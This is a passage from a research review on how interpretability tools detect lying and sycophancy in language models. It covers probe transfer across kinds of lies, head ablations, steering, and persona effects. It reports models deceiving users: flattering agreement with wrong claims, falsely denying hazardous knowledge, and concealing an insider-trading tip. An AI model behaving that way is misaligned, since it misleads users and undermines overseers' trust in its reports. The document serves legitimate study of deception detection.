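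The expectation-inverted data are even harder to interpret as lies. The researchers prompt the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then count its true statements as lies because they violate the user's expectations. Under the usual definitions, someone who says what they believe is not lying. A probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would have an AUROC of 0 on this dataset, and one that perfectly tracked the user's expectations would have an AUROC of 1, so 0.55 fits neither. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, as we might expect when the labels are reversed.

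The sycophancy result is still a problem for using sycophancy as a stand-in for serious deception. As far as these probes could detect, plain false statements had more in common with most of the strategic deception tests than with sycophancy.

### One probe for everything

Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the datasets together, and it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. One direction therefore works across the whole collection, even though training on one dataset at a time didn't find it. So failed transfer doesn't prove that a common direction is absent. Yoo and Skapars's search for transferable components also supports this.

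However, such a direction can exist even when the lies share no internal signal. In the earlier example of a model with two activations, honest answers sit at (0, 0), minor lies at (2, 0) and severe lies at (0, 2). A probe with weights (1, 1) gives every lie a score of 2 and every honest answer a score of 0. It detects both kinds of lie by adding two unrelated signals. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activations at each layer, so a probe has many ways to combine separate signals from ten datasets.

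A better test is to train a probe on several kinds of lie and test it on one left out of training. A probe that merely combined separate signals should fail on the new kind. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on Llama-3.3-70B, with datasets that include insider trading and instructed deception. Probes trained on all the datasets except the one being tested had a mean AUROC of about 0.92, excluding one difficult dataset of false denials. This is better evidence of a common element than success on familiar types, though that element could be a feature of the prompts. By comparison, the detectors that Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned on Gemma models reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types.

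To find both general and specific directions, Ying and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe and removed what it had used. If *h* is a list of activations and *v* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the removal step is:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

This subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *v*, so the next probe has to use a direction at right angles to *v*. The researchers first did this with probes trained on all domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logic to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next four directions also worked across domains. They then removed directions common to smaller groups of domains, and finally trained probes on one domain at a time. Most directions from this last step worked well on their own domain but were close to chance on the others.

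The procedure removes the shared information first, so the directions it then finds are domain-specific by design. The more informative finding is that the remaining information was enough to detect falsehood within a single domain. Models seem to represent truth redundantly, so a probe trained on one domain can perform almost perfectly without using information shared across domains.

The researchers also looked for directions between these extremes. They erased the linear information that predicted truth in one domain, then retrained probes on the others. The new probes still worked on their own domains, but each transferred to only some of the remaining ones, so the domains seem to overlap in different combinations. A mathematical model fitted to these results gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains. The exact groupings are uncertain because the model assumes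 that contributions from different directions add up and favours explanations with few directions.

### Comparing the directions of two probes

The usual way to compare two directions is their *cosine similarity*. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For two probes with weights *w*_A and *w*_B, it is:

cos(A, B) = (*w*_A · *w*_B) / (|*w*_A| × |*w*_B|)

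Judged by cosine similarity, most of Ying and colleagues' probes seemed almost unrelated. The probes for definitions and for facts about the world had a cosine similarity near zero, yet a probe trained on one reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the other.

The reason is that a model's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in most. The researchers estimate that fewer than 100 dimensions account for most of the variation in their data. Two probes can have very different weights in the thousands of remaining dimensions, which lowers their cosine similarity but barely affects their scores. The *Mahalanobis cosine similarity* corrects for this by using Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together:

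cos_Σ(A, B) = (*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B) / (√(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A) × √(*w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B))

Suppose there are two activations that vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1. One probe has weights (1, 1) and the other (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The Mahalanobis version multiplies each product by the variance of that activation:

(100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 × (−1)) / (√101 × √101) = 99 / 101 ≈ 0.98

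The probes differ only in how they weight the second activation, which hardly varies, so they rank almost all examples the same way. The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Each comparison was between the probe under test and a probe trained on the target dataset. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, later showed why the relationship is so close. Let *s* be the difference between a probe's mean scores for lies and for honest answers, divided by the spread within each group. If the groups are equal in size and their scores follow bell curves, then:

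AUROC = Φ(*s* / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the best possible probe separates the two groups very well, the tested probe's Mahalanobis cosine with it is approximately:

cos_Σ ≈ *s* / √(4 + *s*²)

Both quantities depend on *s* alone, and they level off at similar rates.

| *s* | AUROC | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
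| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

In each row, the AUROC exceeds 0.5 by just under 0.6 times the cosine. The relationship held across three models, several layers and 24 datasets, and the Mahalanobis cosine always explained more than 93% of the variance. Some of those datasets were unrelated to truth, such as one for classifying people's gender, so the result is about linear probes in general rather than deception.

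The method is also limited in practice because it needs labelled examples from the target dataset, which researchers lack for severe deception. The relationship weakens if the groups are very unequal in size or if the reference probe is computed by subtracting one group's average from the other's.

Most importantly, the 98% refers to variation in how well probes rank examples that researchers have already collected, and does not measure how often a model lies. In the earlier toy example, models B and C could have identical truth directions, and a probe for minor lies could work perfectly on severe ones in both, even if C told a hundred times as many severe lies as B.

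### How post-training moves sycophancy

A *base model* has learned only to predict text. Developers then use *post-training* to turn it into a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the fictional, logical, empirical and definitional statements before and after post-training, and tested the probes on sycophancy. The AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base model to 0.62 in the chat model for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and from 0.74 to 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The chat figures are a little higher than the 0.55 in the main experiment, possibly because these probes had a stronger penalty on large weights. In two pairs of Qwen models, the decline appeared only with the stronger penalty.

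The researchers suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The evidence is thin, because post-training changes many things at once and nobody has shown that reversing the shift reduces sycophancy. For example, post-training might teach a model to treat users' claims as evidence, which could make the model both more likely to agree and less likely to give answers that look like known falsehoods.

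The sycophancy and lying directions are not completely separate. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 between them in the attention heads that contribute most to both behaviors. But the Llama results show that the amount of overlap depends on training, so two kinds of lie that share a direction in a model may not still share it after further training.

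### Detecting is easier than steering

A direction that reveals a lie may have no effect on whether the model tells it. To test this, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured the change in this quantity:

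log P(correct) − log P(wrong)

Steering with the directions specific to one domain raised the log ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by 0.05 on average, and steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The ratio itself therefore rose by about 5% in the first case and fell by about 7% in the second, which is too little to change many answers. The general direction made both answers more likely, but it raised the wrong answer's probability proportionally more.

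Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones and that only the specific ones influence the model. That would fit the example with weights (1, 1). But the experiment tested factual accuracy, which favoured the specific directions because most of them came from factual datasets, while the general direction also reflected sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The experiment did not test whether steering can stop a model from deceiving someone.

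*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a similar result in a game that does involve deception. The model learns a secret value of 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Training on both kinds of conversation gave an accurate probe, while training only on conversations with allies gave a reversed one. Yet in a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, steering with the worse probe's direction had more effect. When the true value was 1, it moved the share of truthful answers to rivals between 16% and 93%, depending on the strength and sign of the steering, while the better probe's direction moved it only between 37% and 52%. Luikham also found a mismatch between the ability to detect deception and the ability to control it.

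### The case against a single direction in Gemma 3

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, argues that deception has no single direction. He studied four Gemma 3 models, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using three datasets. In the first, the prompt told the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. The second involved deceptive roleplay, and the third contained answers that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs. Probes trained on one dataset had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on new examples from that dataset, but most did badly on the other two.

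| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts → roleplay | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Facts → beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Roleplay → facts | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Roleplay → beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Beliefs → facts | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| Beliefs → roleplay | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception become more separate as models grow. From the smallest model to the largest, the average transfer AUROCs are 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42, so only the largest model fits that conclusion. Its average is low largely because two transfers are strongly reversed, with scores well below 0.5, and a reversed probe still carries information. The average distance from 0.5 in either direction is 0.13, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.17, which shows no clear trend.

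A probe might also fail because the best layer to probe differs between its training dataset and the target dataset. Kumar checked this in the two largest models by retraining each probe at the layer that worked best for the target. The average AUROC fell slightly, by 0.048 and 0.028, which suggests that the choice of layer wasn't the problem. However, he gives the averages before retraining as 0.711 and 0.602, while the transfers in the table average 0.575 and 0.418, so it is unclear how reliable the check is.

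Even if the layers don't explain the poor transfer, it doesn't rule out a common direction. Ying and colleagues found a direction that transfer between pairs of datasets had missed by training one probe on multiple datasets together, and Kumar did not try this with the three datasets.

Kumar's other argument against a single direction, which he considers decisive, is that a probe works better with five dimensions than with one. He reduced the activations for the factual questions to their top principal component, the direction along which they vary most, and trained a probe on that alone. Its AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80, depending on the model. With five components, it was at least 0.91.

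But an ordinary linear probe is itself a single direction, and Kumar's ordinary probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on the same dataset. The top component need not be the direction that separates lies from honest answers. Suppose one activation varies widely with the topic of the question, while another is always 1 for lies and −1 for honest answers. The top component will follow the topic and be useless for detecting lies, even though the second activation detects them perfectly. Ying and colleagues saw something like this in Llama, where true and false statements were mixed along the directions of greatest variation even though probes could separate them.

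A single direction for lying could also explain the improvement with five components. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the components, and each component is a weighted sum of the activations, so the probe still uses one direction in the activations. Kumar's test shows only that the useful direction isn't the top component.

Kumar also ran a principal component analysis on the differences between matching deceptive and honest activations, and found no component larger than he would expect by chance. This doesn't rule out a common direction. Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average, which may have removed any shift common to all the lies.

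### What the Gemma probes detect

Kumar's probes could distinguish his honest and deceptive examples without relying on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word. If lying takes extra effort, as some theories of human lie detection assume, a probe might simply detect uncertainty. But the correlation between probe scores and entropy never exceeded 0.454 in absolute value, and its sign changed between models and datasets. When Kumar removed the part of the activations that entropy could predict, no AUROC fell by more than 0.004.

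The probes may have relied on the prompt instead. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled as deceptive contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie. One model, for instance, was told to lie about which mammal builds a lodge but named the beaver. The probe detected failed lies about as well as successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 respectively in the 4-billion-parameter model, and 0.998 and 1.000 in the largest model.

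A detector of false statements should have done much worse on the failed lies. The probe may instead detect an intention to deceive, or just an instruction to deceive. Kumar thinks the second is more likely but can't rule out the first. He identified failed lies crudely, by checking whether replies contained the exact words of the answer key. One reply was counted as a successful lie because it said "World War II" where the key said "WWII". But such errors can't explain why the probe gave high scores to answers that did contain the correct words.

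The probes' performance also depended on the style of the answer. When the prompt told the largest model to write like Shakespeare, like a child, in slang or sarcastically, the mean AUROC was 0.485. It rose to 0.983 on those styles after Kumar added examples in four other styles to the training data. He attributes the improvement to the more varied training, but he had also switched to a different layer. A probe at the new layer scored 0.921 without the extra styles, so most of the improvement came from the switch.

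### The same words, true or false

To separate the effect of lying from the effects of the prompt and the wording, researchers need lies that look exactly like honest answers. Some of the false denials that Al Zami and colleagues studied nearly meet this requirement. As in Moustafa and colleagues' experiment, the model denied hazardous knowledge that it had shown elsewhere. Llama-3.3-70B gave the exact response "I do not know the answer" 190 times, and 78 of these responses were lies while 112 were honest.

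Al Zami and colleagues compared two kinds of direction. They found a *persona direction* by having the model play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between the average activations. They found a *knowledge direction* using 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denials after every question, so the difference in activations could not come from the words of the reply.

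The persona direction did well on several other kinds of lie, but on Llama's identically worded denials it did no better than random directions. It had mainly responded to how a reply was phrased. The knowledge direction separated the lies from the honest denials on two of the four models tested, and narrowly on a third. Because the lies and the honest denials followed different questions, differences between the questions could have contributed to this separation.

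Adding the two directions gave a better average than a standard probe at the same depth on all four models, although both methods were close to chance on Qwen. On Llama, the sum did no better overall than the persona direction alone, so the combination isn't a general solution.

The knowledge direction helps detect false denials, but it isn't a direction for lying, since it would presumably respond just as strongly if the model knew the answer and gave it. A false denial requires both knowledge of the answer and something that makes the model withhold it. Minor and severe lies could share the knowledge component simply because the model knows the relevant facts, even if its reasons for hiding them are entirely different.

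## Shared attention heads, and what happens when they are switched off

A direction can separate lies from honest answers without affecting what the model says, so to find out what produces an answer, researchers have to change parts of the model and see whether the answer changes. Pandey did this on a large scale in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* and found a large overlap between the attention heads involved in sycophancy and those involved in recognising and telling falsehoods. But the overlap only links minor forms of dishonesty to one another, and much of it may come from the ability to notice an error, which honest models need too.

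### How to test what a head does

Suppose a user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Sydney and asks, "Am I correct?" A researcher wants to know which heads influence the reply. Large models have thousands of heads, so she starts by ranking them. She runs the model on many questions, once with a wrong answer from the user and once with a right one, and records what each head adds to the model's activations. The head's score is the length of the difference:

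importance = | average output for wrong claims − average output for right claims |

A head whose average output is (3, 4) for wrong claims and (0, 0) for right ones scores 5. The score is high for any head that responds differently to the two kinds of claim, whether or not the rest of the model uses that difference.

*Activation patching* tests whether the model uses it. The researcher saves the head's output when the user says "Canberra", runs the model again with "Sydney", and swaps in the saved output. She measures how far this shifts the model's preference for "yes" over "no", which is log P(yes) − log P(no). Suppose the preference is 4 with Canberra, −2 with Sydney and 1 after the swap. Then:

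share restored = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.5

This one head moved the model halfway from one answer to the other.

The head might affect the answer directly or by passing information to later heads. *Path patching* separates these routes by sending the saved output to only one later component while the others still receive the original. Repeating this for many pairs of components produces a map of connections, or *edges*, each with its own measured effect.

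Researchers can ablate a head by replacing its output with zeros or with its average output. The second method, *mean-ablation*, usually disturbs the later layers less. *Projection ablation* leaves the heads in place and subtracts one direction from the activations. Ying and colleagues used it to remove truth directions one at a time.

Patching and ablation can give different results for the same head. If two heads both carry the information that Sydney is wrong, swapping the output of one (patching) may change the answer, but removing it (ablation) may have no effect because the other still carries the information. The head is then *sufficient* to change the answer but not *necessary* for it.

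### The same heads in twelve models

Pandey studied twelve open models from five developers, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. His sycophancy task uses the "Am I correct?" question with trivia. In a second task, which he calls "factual lying", the model judges whether a statement is true or false. For both tasks he compared wrong answers with right ones, using different trivia questions for each.

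In each model, he took a number of top heads about equal to the square root of the total. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so he compared the top 15 for each task. Two random sets of 15 would share about one head (15 × 15 / 208), but these shared 13. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% in Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67%. In eight of the models, he also shuffled the heads within each layer, and the real overlap was far larger than chance. The overlap therefore doesn't arise just because important heads cluster in the same layers.

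The overlap seems to depend on judging correctness. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task in Gemma-2-2B with another that required the same judgement, the overlap stayed at 13 of 15. When the replacement task didn't require that judgement, the overlap fell to 5.

He also ranked heads for instructed lying in seven models by comparing prompts that told the model to assert a wrong answer with prompts that told it to answer truthfully. The table shows the share of the top sycophancy heads that are also top heads for the other two tasks. Llama-3.3-70B is an updated version of one of the original twelve models.

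| Model | Shared with true-or-false judgements | Shared with instructed lying |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 74% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72% | 62% |
| Phi-4 | 40% | 25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71% | 36% |

In every model except Qwen3-8B, sycophancy shares fewer top attention heads with instructed lying than with judging a statement. In Gemma-2-2B, it shares 6 of 15 heads with instructed lying, barely more than the 5 it shares with a task that doesn't involve correctness. However, the lying and honest prompts contain different instructions, so some of the top heads for instructed lying may respond to the instruction. This would reduce the overlap even if the model produced false answers the same way in both tasks.

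### Following the connections

Two tasks could use the same heads in different ways, so Pandey traced the connections, or edges, between heads. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 edges on sycophancy and on true-or-false judgements correlated at 0.993. For the 216 edges common to all three tasks, the correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.973 to 0.996. In Phi-4, they ranged from 0.988 to 0.995.

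These correlations are very high, but the three-way comparison in Gemma leaves out any connection that only one or two of the tasks use. A few strong edges can also dominate a correlation. If one edge has a large effect in both tasks and the other 215 have almost none, the correlation will be close to 1 even if the effects of the weak edges differ between tasks.

Swapping heads one at a time gave more mixed results. Pandey did this in three models with up to 8 billion parameters and compared the 15 heads with the largest effects on each task. The overlap was 10 of 15 in Gemma-2-2B and 11 of 15 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 of 15 (20%) in Llama-3.1-8B, where the importance scores had given 21 of 32 (66%). Three shared heads is still more than chance would produce, but the drop is a reason to treat the twelve-model figures with caution, because they all come from the importance scores. In these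 three models, the scores correlated with the effects of swapping at only 0.41 to 0.61.

### Switching the heads off

In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the 13 shared heads made the model agree with users who were wrong 81% of the time, up from 28%. Its accuracy on true-or-false questions hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference, not knowledge.

Removing these heads in Gemma did not make false answers rarer, as it should have if they were a circuit for producing lies. They seem to help the model contradict the user. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, had agreed with every wrong user, and zeroing its shared heads reduced agreement by 61 percentage points. A developer who knew only that the heads overlapped could not tell whether removing them would make a model more honest or less.

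Gemma's stable accuracy also complicates the claim that the two tasks depend on the same components. If both needed these heads, zeroing them should have lowered performance on both. Patching suggests that the heads carry usable information in the true-or-false task, so the model may have other ways to classify statements when no user is involved.

Zeroing the heads might also have made Gemma more inclined to approve of whatever it reads. This would make it agree with wrong users more often, and the accuracy figure can't rule this out. Suppose the test contains 100 true and 100 false statements, and the model initially judges 69 of each correctly. If it then answers "true" more often, it might get 90 of the true statements right and only 50 of the false ones. Its overall accuracy would rise from 69% to 70%, even though it had become much worse at rejecting false statements.

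Some of Pandey's other results fit this explanation. In Gemma, one end of the shared direction makes words such as "neither" and "none" more likely, while the other does the same for "yup" and "agreed". Removing the sycophancy direction from Gemma-2-27B raised its agreement with wrong users from 10.5% to 100%. Researchers could distinguish a general readiness to approve from deference by checking whether agreement with users who are right also rises, and by measuring accuracy separately on true and false statements.

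Removing heads with large outputs doesn't fully explain the effect. Pandey compared the shared heads with random heads whose output weights were equally large. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the shared heads shifted the preference between answers by 3.91, compared with 0.61 for the matched heads. The difference was large in most of the six models he tested, but in Mistral-7B the shifts were 0.45 and 0.31.

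### Why the largest models resist ablation

Patching and ablation gave different results in Llama-3.1-70B. Patching in the outputs of the shared heads closed about 13% of the gap between the right-claim and wrong-claim answers, while patching random heads closed less than 1%. But mean-ablating the same shared heads changed sycophancy by only 3.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17. Pandey suggests that large models have redundant pathways that compensate for the ablated heads. That is plausible, since the 57 heads are only about 1% of the total, but the results would be the same if the heads played only a minor part.

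Mean-ablation also had little effect in Llama-3.3-70B, where sycophancy rose by 3 points. Pandey attributes this to the model's low starting rate of 3.5%, which left little room for change. But removing the sycophancy direction raised the rate by 27 points, so there was plenty of room for an increase.

The success of projection ablation doesn't show that the heads are necessary either. It removes a direction from the activations regardless of which components contributed to it, so it would also remove contributions from heads outside the shared set. The best evidence at this scale is therefore that the model depends on a direction that the shared heads contribute to. To set an upper limit on severe lies by disabling a component, researchers would need one that the model cannot work around, and this set doesn't meet that requirement.

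### Does the model know the user is wrong?

Pandey argues that a sycophantic model recognises the user's error and agrees anyway. However, his ranking compares wrong claims with right ones, before the model has answered, rather than directly comparing sycophantic answers with honest ones. Gemma-2-2B contradicts most users who are wrong, and Llama-3.3-70B contradicts nearly all of them. The "sycophancy heads" may therefore come largely from conversations in which the model was not sycophantic. They show that the model usually responds differently to right and wrong claims, but it may not have done so when it gave in.

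To look at those cases, Pandey used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. He split the prompts with wrong claims by whether the model eventually agreed, and measured the difference between the two groups at each layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference was largest about three-quarters of the way through the model and then fell by more than half. Pandey interprets this as the model computing the right answer and then overriding it.

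This interpretation doesn't follow from the difference alone. If the model had recognised the error equally well in both groups and overridden that recognition late in one, the groups should have looked similar in the middle layers and separated near the end. A large difference in the middle layers could mean that the model recognised the error less well in the conversations where it gave in. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was largest at the final layer, with no sign of a separate override.

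The name "factual lying" also implies more than the task involves. Pandey says that he uses "lying" for an internal signal that distinguishes true from false statements, and that he makes no claim about intent. A model that correctly labels a statement false isn't lying to anyone, and in the instructed task the reason to lie comes from the prompt. None of these tasks requires the model to pursue a goal by misleading someone. The results might extend to the insider trader's denial that it received a tip, since registering that the denial is false would be useful to the model, but they are less likely to extend to a report that leaves the tip out.

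### Less sycophancy, same heads

Meta's update from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B changed the post-training but started from the same base model. Pandey compared the two versions.

| Measurement | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong users | 39% | 3.5% |
| Shared heads among the top 72 | 57 | 51 |
| Increase in agreement after removing the sycophancy direction | 10.5 points | 27 points |

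Sycophancy fell about elevenfold, while the number of shared heads fell by about a tenth. When another developer trained Mistral-7B further to make Zephyr-7B, sycophancy rose 3.6-fold, but the correlation between the head rankings for the two tasks stayed at about 0.85. As with models A and B in the toy example, versions with similar machinery can differ greatly in how often they give false answers. If we found the circuit in a new model, we would still know little about how sycophantic that model is, and even less about how often it would conceal a forbidden trade.

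Pandey describes the circuit as masked by the update and warns that some prompts might bring the old behaviour back. That is possible, but the heads would probably persist even if the improvement were secure, because a model has to recognise a wrong claim to correct it. An honest model may rely on this signal more than a sycophantic one does, which would also explain why removing the direction had a larger effect after the update.

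Pandey tested the effect of training more directly with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. He trained two small models on 1,000 pairs. The preferred reply corrected the user when they were wrong and agreed when they were right, so a model couldn't succeed by always disagreeing. As a control, he used the same prompts but chose the preferred replies at random.

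Agreement with users who were wrong fell from 28% to 2% in a chat version of Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. The AUROC of a probe trained on sycophancy prompts and tested on true and false statements hardly changed, going from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Both changes were within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set beforehand. The random control changed the AUROC by no more than 0.002.

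This is better evidence than the Llama comparison, because Pandey controlled the training. It shows that a developer can greatly reduce sycophancy while leaving the model's ability to distinguish true from false claims mostly intact. After the training, he measured probe transfer but didn't test whether the models also told fewer lies of other kinds, which would matter for forecasting.

### Sharing a head without sharing a direction

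The importance score measures the size of a head's response but not its direction. Suppose a head responds to a factual error by adding (3, 0) to the activations and to a disputed opinion by adding (0, 3). The head scores 3 in both tasks and counts as shared, even though the two outputs are at right angles. Zeroing the head would remove both outputs, but removing the direction (1, 0) from the activations would affect only the response to the factual error.

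Conversely, a probe could transfer perfectly between two tasks that have no heads in common. This could happen if one head adds (3, 0) in response to a factual error and a different head adds (3, 0) in response to an opinion.

Pandey found something like the first case when he tested agreement with opinions, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza. The opinion and factual tasks shared many heads, but the cosine between their directions was below 0.14 in every model he tested. Zeroing the shared heads reduced agreement with opinions by 6.5 points in Llama-3.3-70B, whereas in Gemma-2-2B it shifted the model's underlying preference slightly towards agreeing. The directions for sycophancy and true-or-false judgements are more similar, but their cosine was negative in some of Qwen3-8B's top heads.

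Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, argue that sycophancy itself consists of separate behaviours. They studied agreement with false claims (such as 18 − 12 = 5), agreement with true claims, and exaggerated praise of the user. For each behaviour, they computed a direction by subtracting the model's average activations without the behaviour from its average activations with it. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. It fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered in later layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both.

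Steering supported the separation. Adding the direction for false agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across the layers, while the larger of its effects on the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. The directions also had mostly separate effects on harder questions about popular misconceptions. However, the unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim on the arithmetic and simple factual questions. The steering therefore shows what can induce such agreement, which may differ from what normally causes it.

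These results are more compatible with Pandey's than they seem. Agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with a true one differ in whether the claim is true, so the separation in later layers may partly reflect the same error signal that Pandey traced to particular heads. Vennemeyer and colleagues also studied total activations, to which many components contribute, so the same heads could be writing all three directions. The result for praise is more informative because it suggests that a model's tendency to flatter people may be only weak evidence of its tendency to agree with falsehoods, even though researchers call both sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophancy relates to deception.

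The degree of separation also depends on the model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared models giving in to users on facts with models giving in on opinions. The assistant first corrected a false claim or took a neutral position on an opinion, and the user then pushed back. In Gemma-3-12B, the directions for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine of 0.84, and steering with either one worked about as well on the other behaviour as on its own. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was −0.11. Steering with the opinion direction changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, but the factual direction changed it by only 19.

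Gemma's high cosine may differ from Pandey's finding that the factual and opinion directions are almost unrelated because the two studies measured different things. Baez and colleagues compared replies that gave in with replies that held firm, and a model can give in on both facts and opinions. Pandey's factual direction separates right claims from wrong ones, and a disputed opinion is neither. The studies also used different models, so the choice of contrast may not fully explain the difference in results.

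A similar difference probably explains why Pandey found better transfer between sycophancy and truth than Ying and colleagues did. Ying and colleagues tested whether the model had switched its answer to please the user, while Pandey tested whether the user was wrong, which is much closer to detecting a false statement. His sycophancy probes reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 on true and false statements in three models, though only 0.61 in the smallest. He suggests a different explanation, that Ying and colleagues' probes learned quirks of their training data, whereas subtracting averages isolates what the tasks share. But his appendix describes the probe behind these scores as an ordinary logistic regression on the full activations, the kind of probe he criticises.

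### Truth directions and personas

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) tests whether a truth direction whose reading changes when a model states falsehoods also causes those falsehoods. Ghosh told models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models called 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Truth probe readings also shifted towards "true", as they would if the persona had changed the answers by changing the models' internal sense of truth.

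But removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. A probe at the position of the answer accounted for just 1% to 18% of the effect, even though its readings correlated with what the model said at 0.82 to 0.94. Most of the persona's influence on the answer must have come through other mechanisms. This fits the weak effect that Ying and colleagues found when they steered with a general truth direction.

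Ghosh is more confident that the persona shifts the probe readings than about the mechanism, and his results cover only linear probes. Still, in his experiment a probe's readings followed the answers closely even though the activity it measured did little to cause them. Similar readings for small lies and for a concealed trade would therefore not establish that the two share a cause.

Pandey's projection ablations had much larger effects, so removing a truth-related direction can affect a model's output. He took his direction from prompts of the same form as those he tested, at the point where the model was about to output whether the user was right. The direction may therefore have included the model's preparation to output "no", which a direction trained on other statements would be less likely to capture.

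### Lies told on instruction or for gain

Before Pandey's study, researchers had traced instructed lying to small sets of attention heads. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to lie on true-or-false questions, which reduced its accuracy to 2%. Swapping in attention outputs from an honest run at five neighbouring layers raised accuracy to 63%. Only 46 heads in those layers, 0.9% of the model's total, affected the result. *Can LLMs Lie?* found that a few heads in layers 13 and 15 of Llama-3.1-8B had an unusually large effect on lying, and that the model lied less when their outputs were set to zero.

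Heads found this way might carry the instruction to lie rather than a general ability to deceive. Copying a head's output from an honest run can also copy the effect of the honest instruction, so the patched model may just be following a different instruction. In a model that deceives without being told to, that signal would have to come from something else.

*Representations in Motion* (2026) comes closer to strategic deception. Its single-head patching located the strongest effects in layers 13 to 15. A separate test uses prompts that give the model a strong incentive to lie but do not instruct it to, such as one that casts it as a salesperson who badly needs a high reward. The study compares the path of the activations through the layers under these prompts with their path during explicit lying. Similar paths would suggest similar processing, but they would not show that the same heads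 cause both kinds of lie.

Researchers could test this with Shkolnikov's two versions of the trading simulation, which differ in whether the manager already knows about the insider tip. They could ask the trader a yes-or-no question about the tip, swap head outputs between the two versions, and see which heads change the trader's preference for concealment. They could then zero the heads that respond to a wrong claim about Sydney and check whether the trader still hides the tip.

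## Features seen in models that deceive, from games to frontier models

Pandey started with simple tasks and looked for the parts of the model involved. Researchers can also start with serious deception by catching a model deceiving someone, seeing which features are active at that moment, and checking whether the same features are active when it tells a small lie. Several teams have taken the first two steps, and Anthropic has done so with some of its most capable models, but the comparison with small lies is mostly missing.

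### How a feature gets its name

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of patterns by making the following quantity as small as possible during training:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The second term penalises descriptions that use many features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a model has only two activations, with values (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could describe the activations as 3 of the first pattern plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third. Both descriptions are exact, but the strengths sum to 7 in the first and 5 in the second, so training favours the second.

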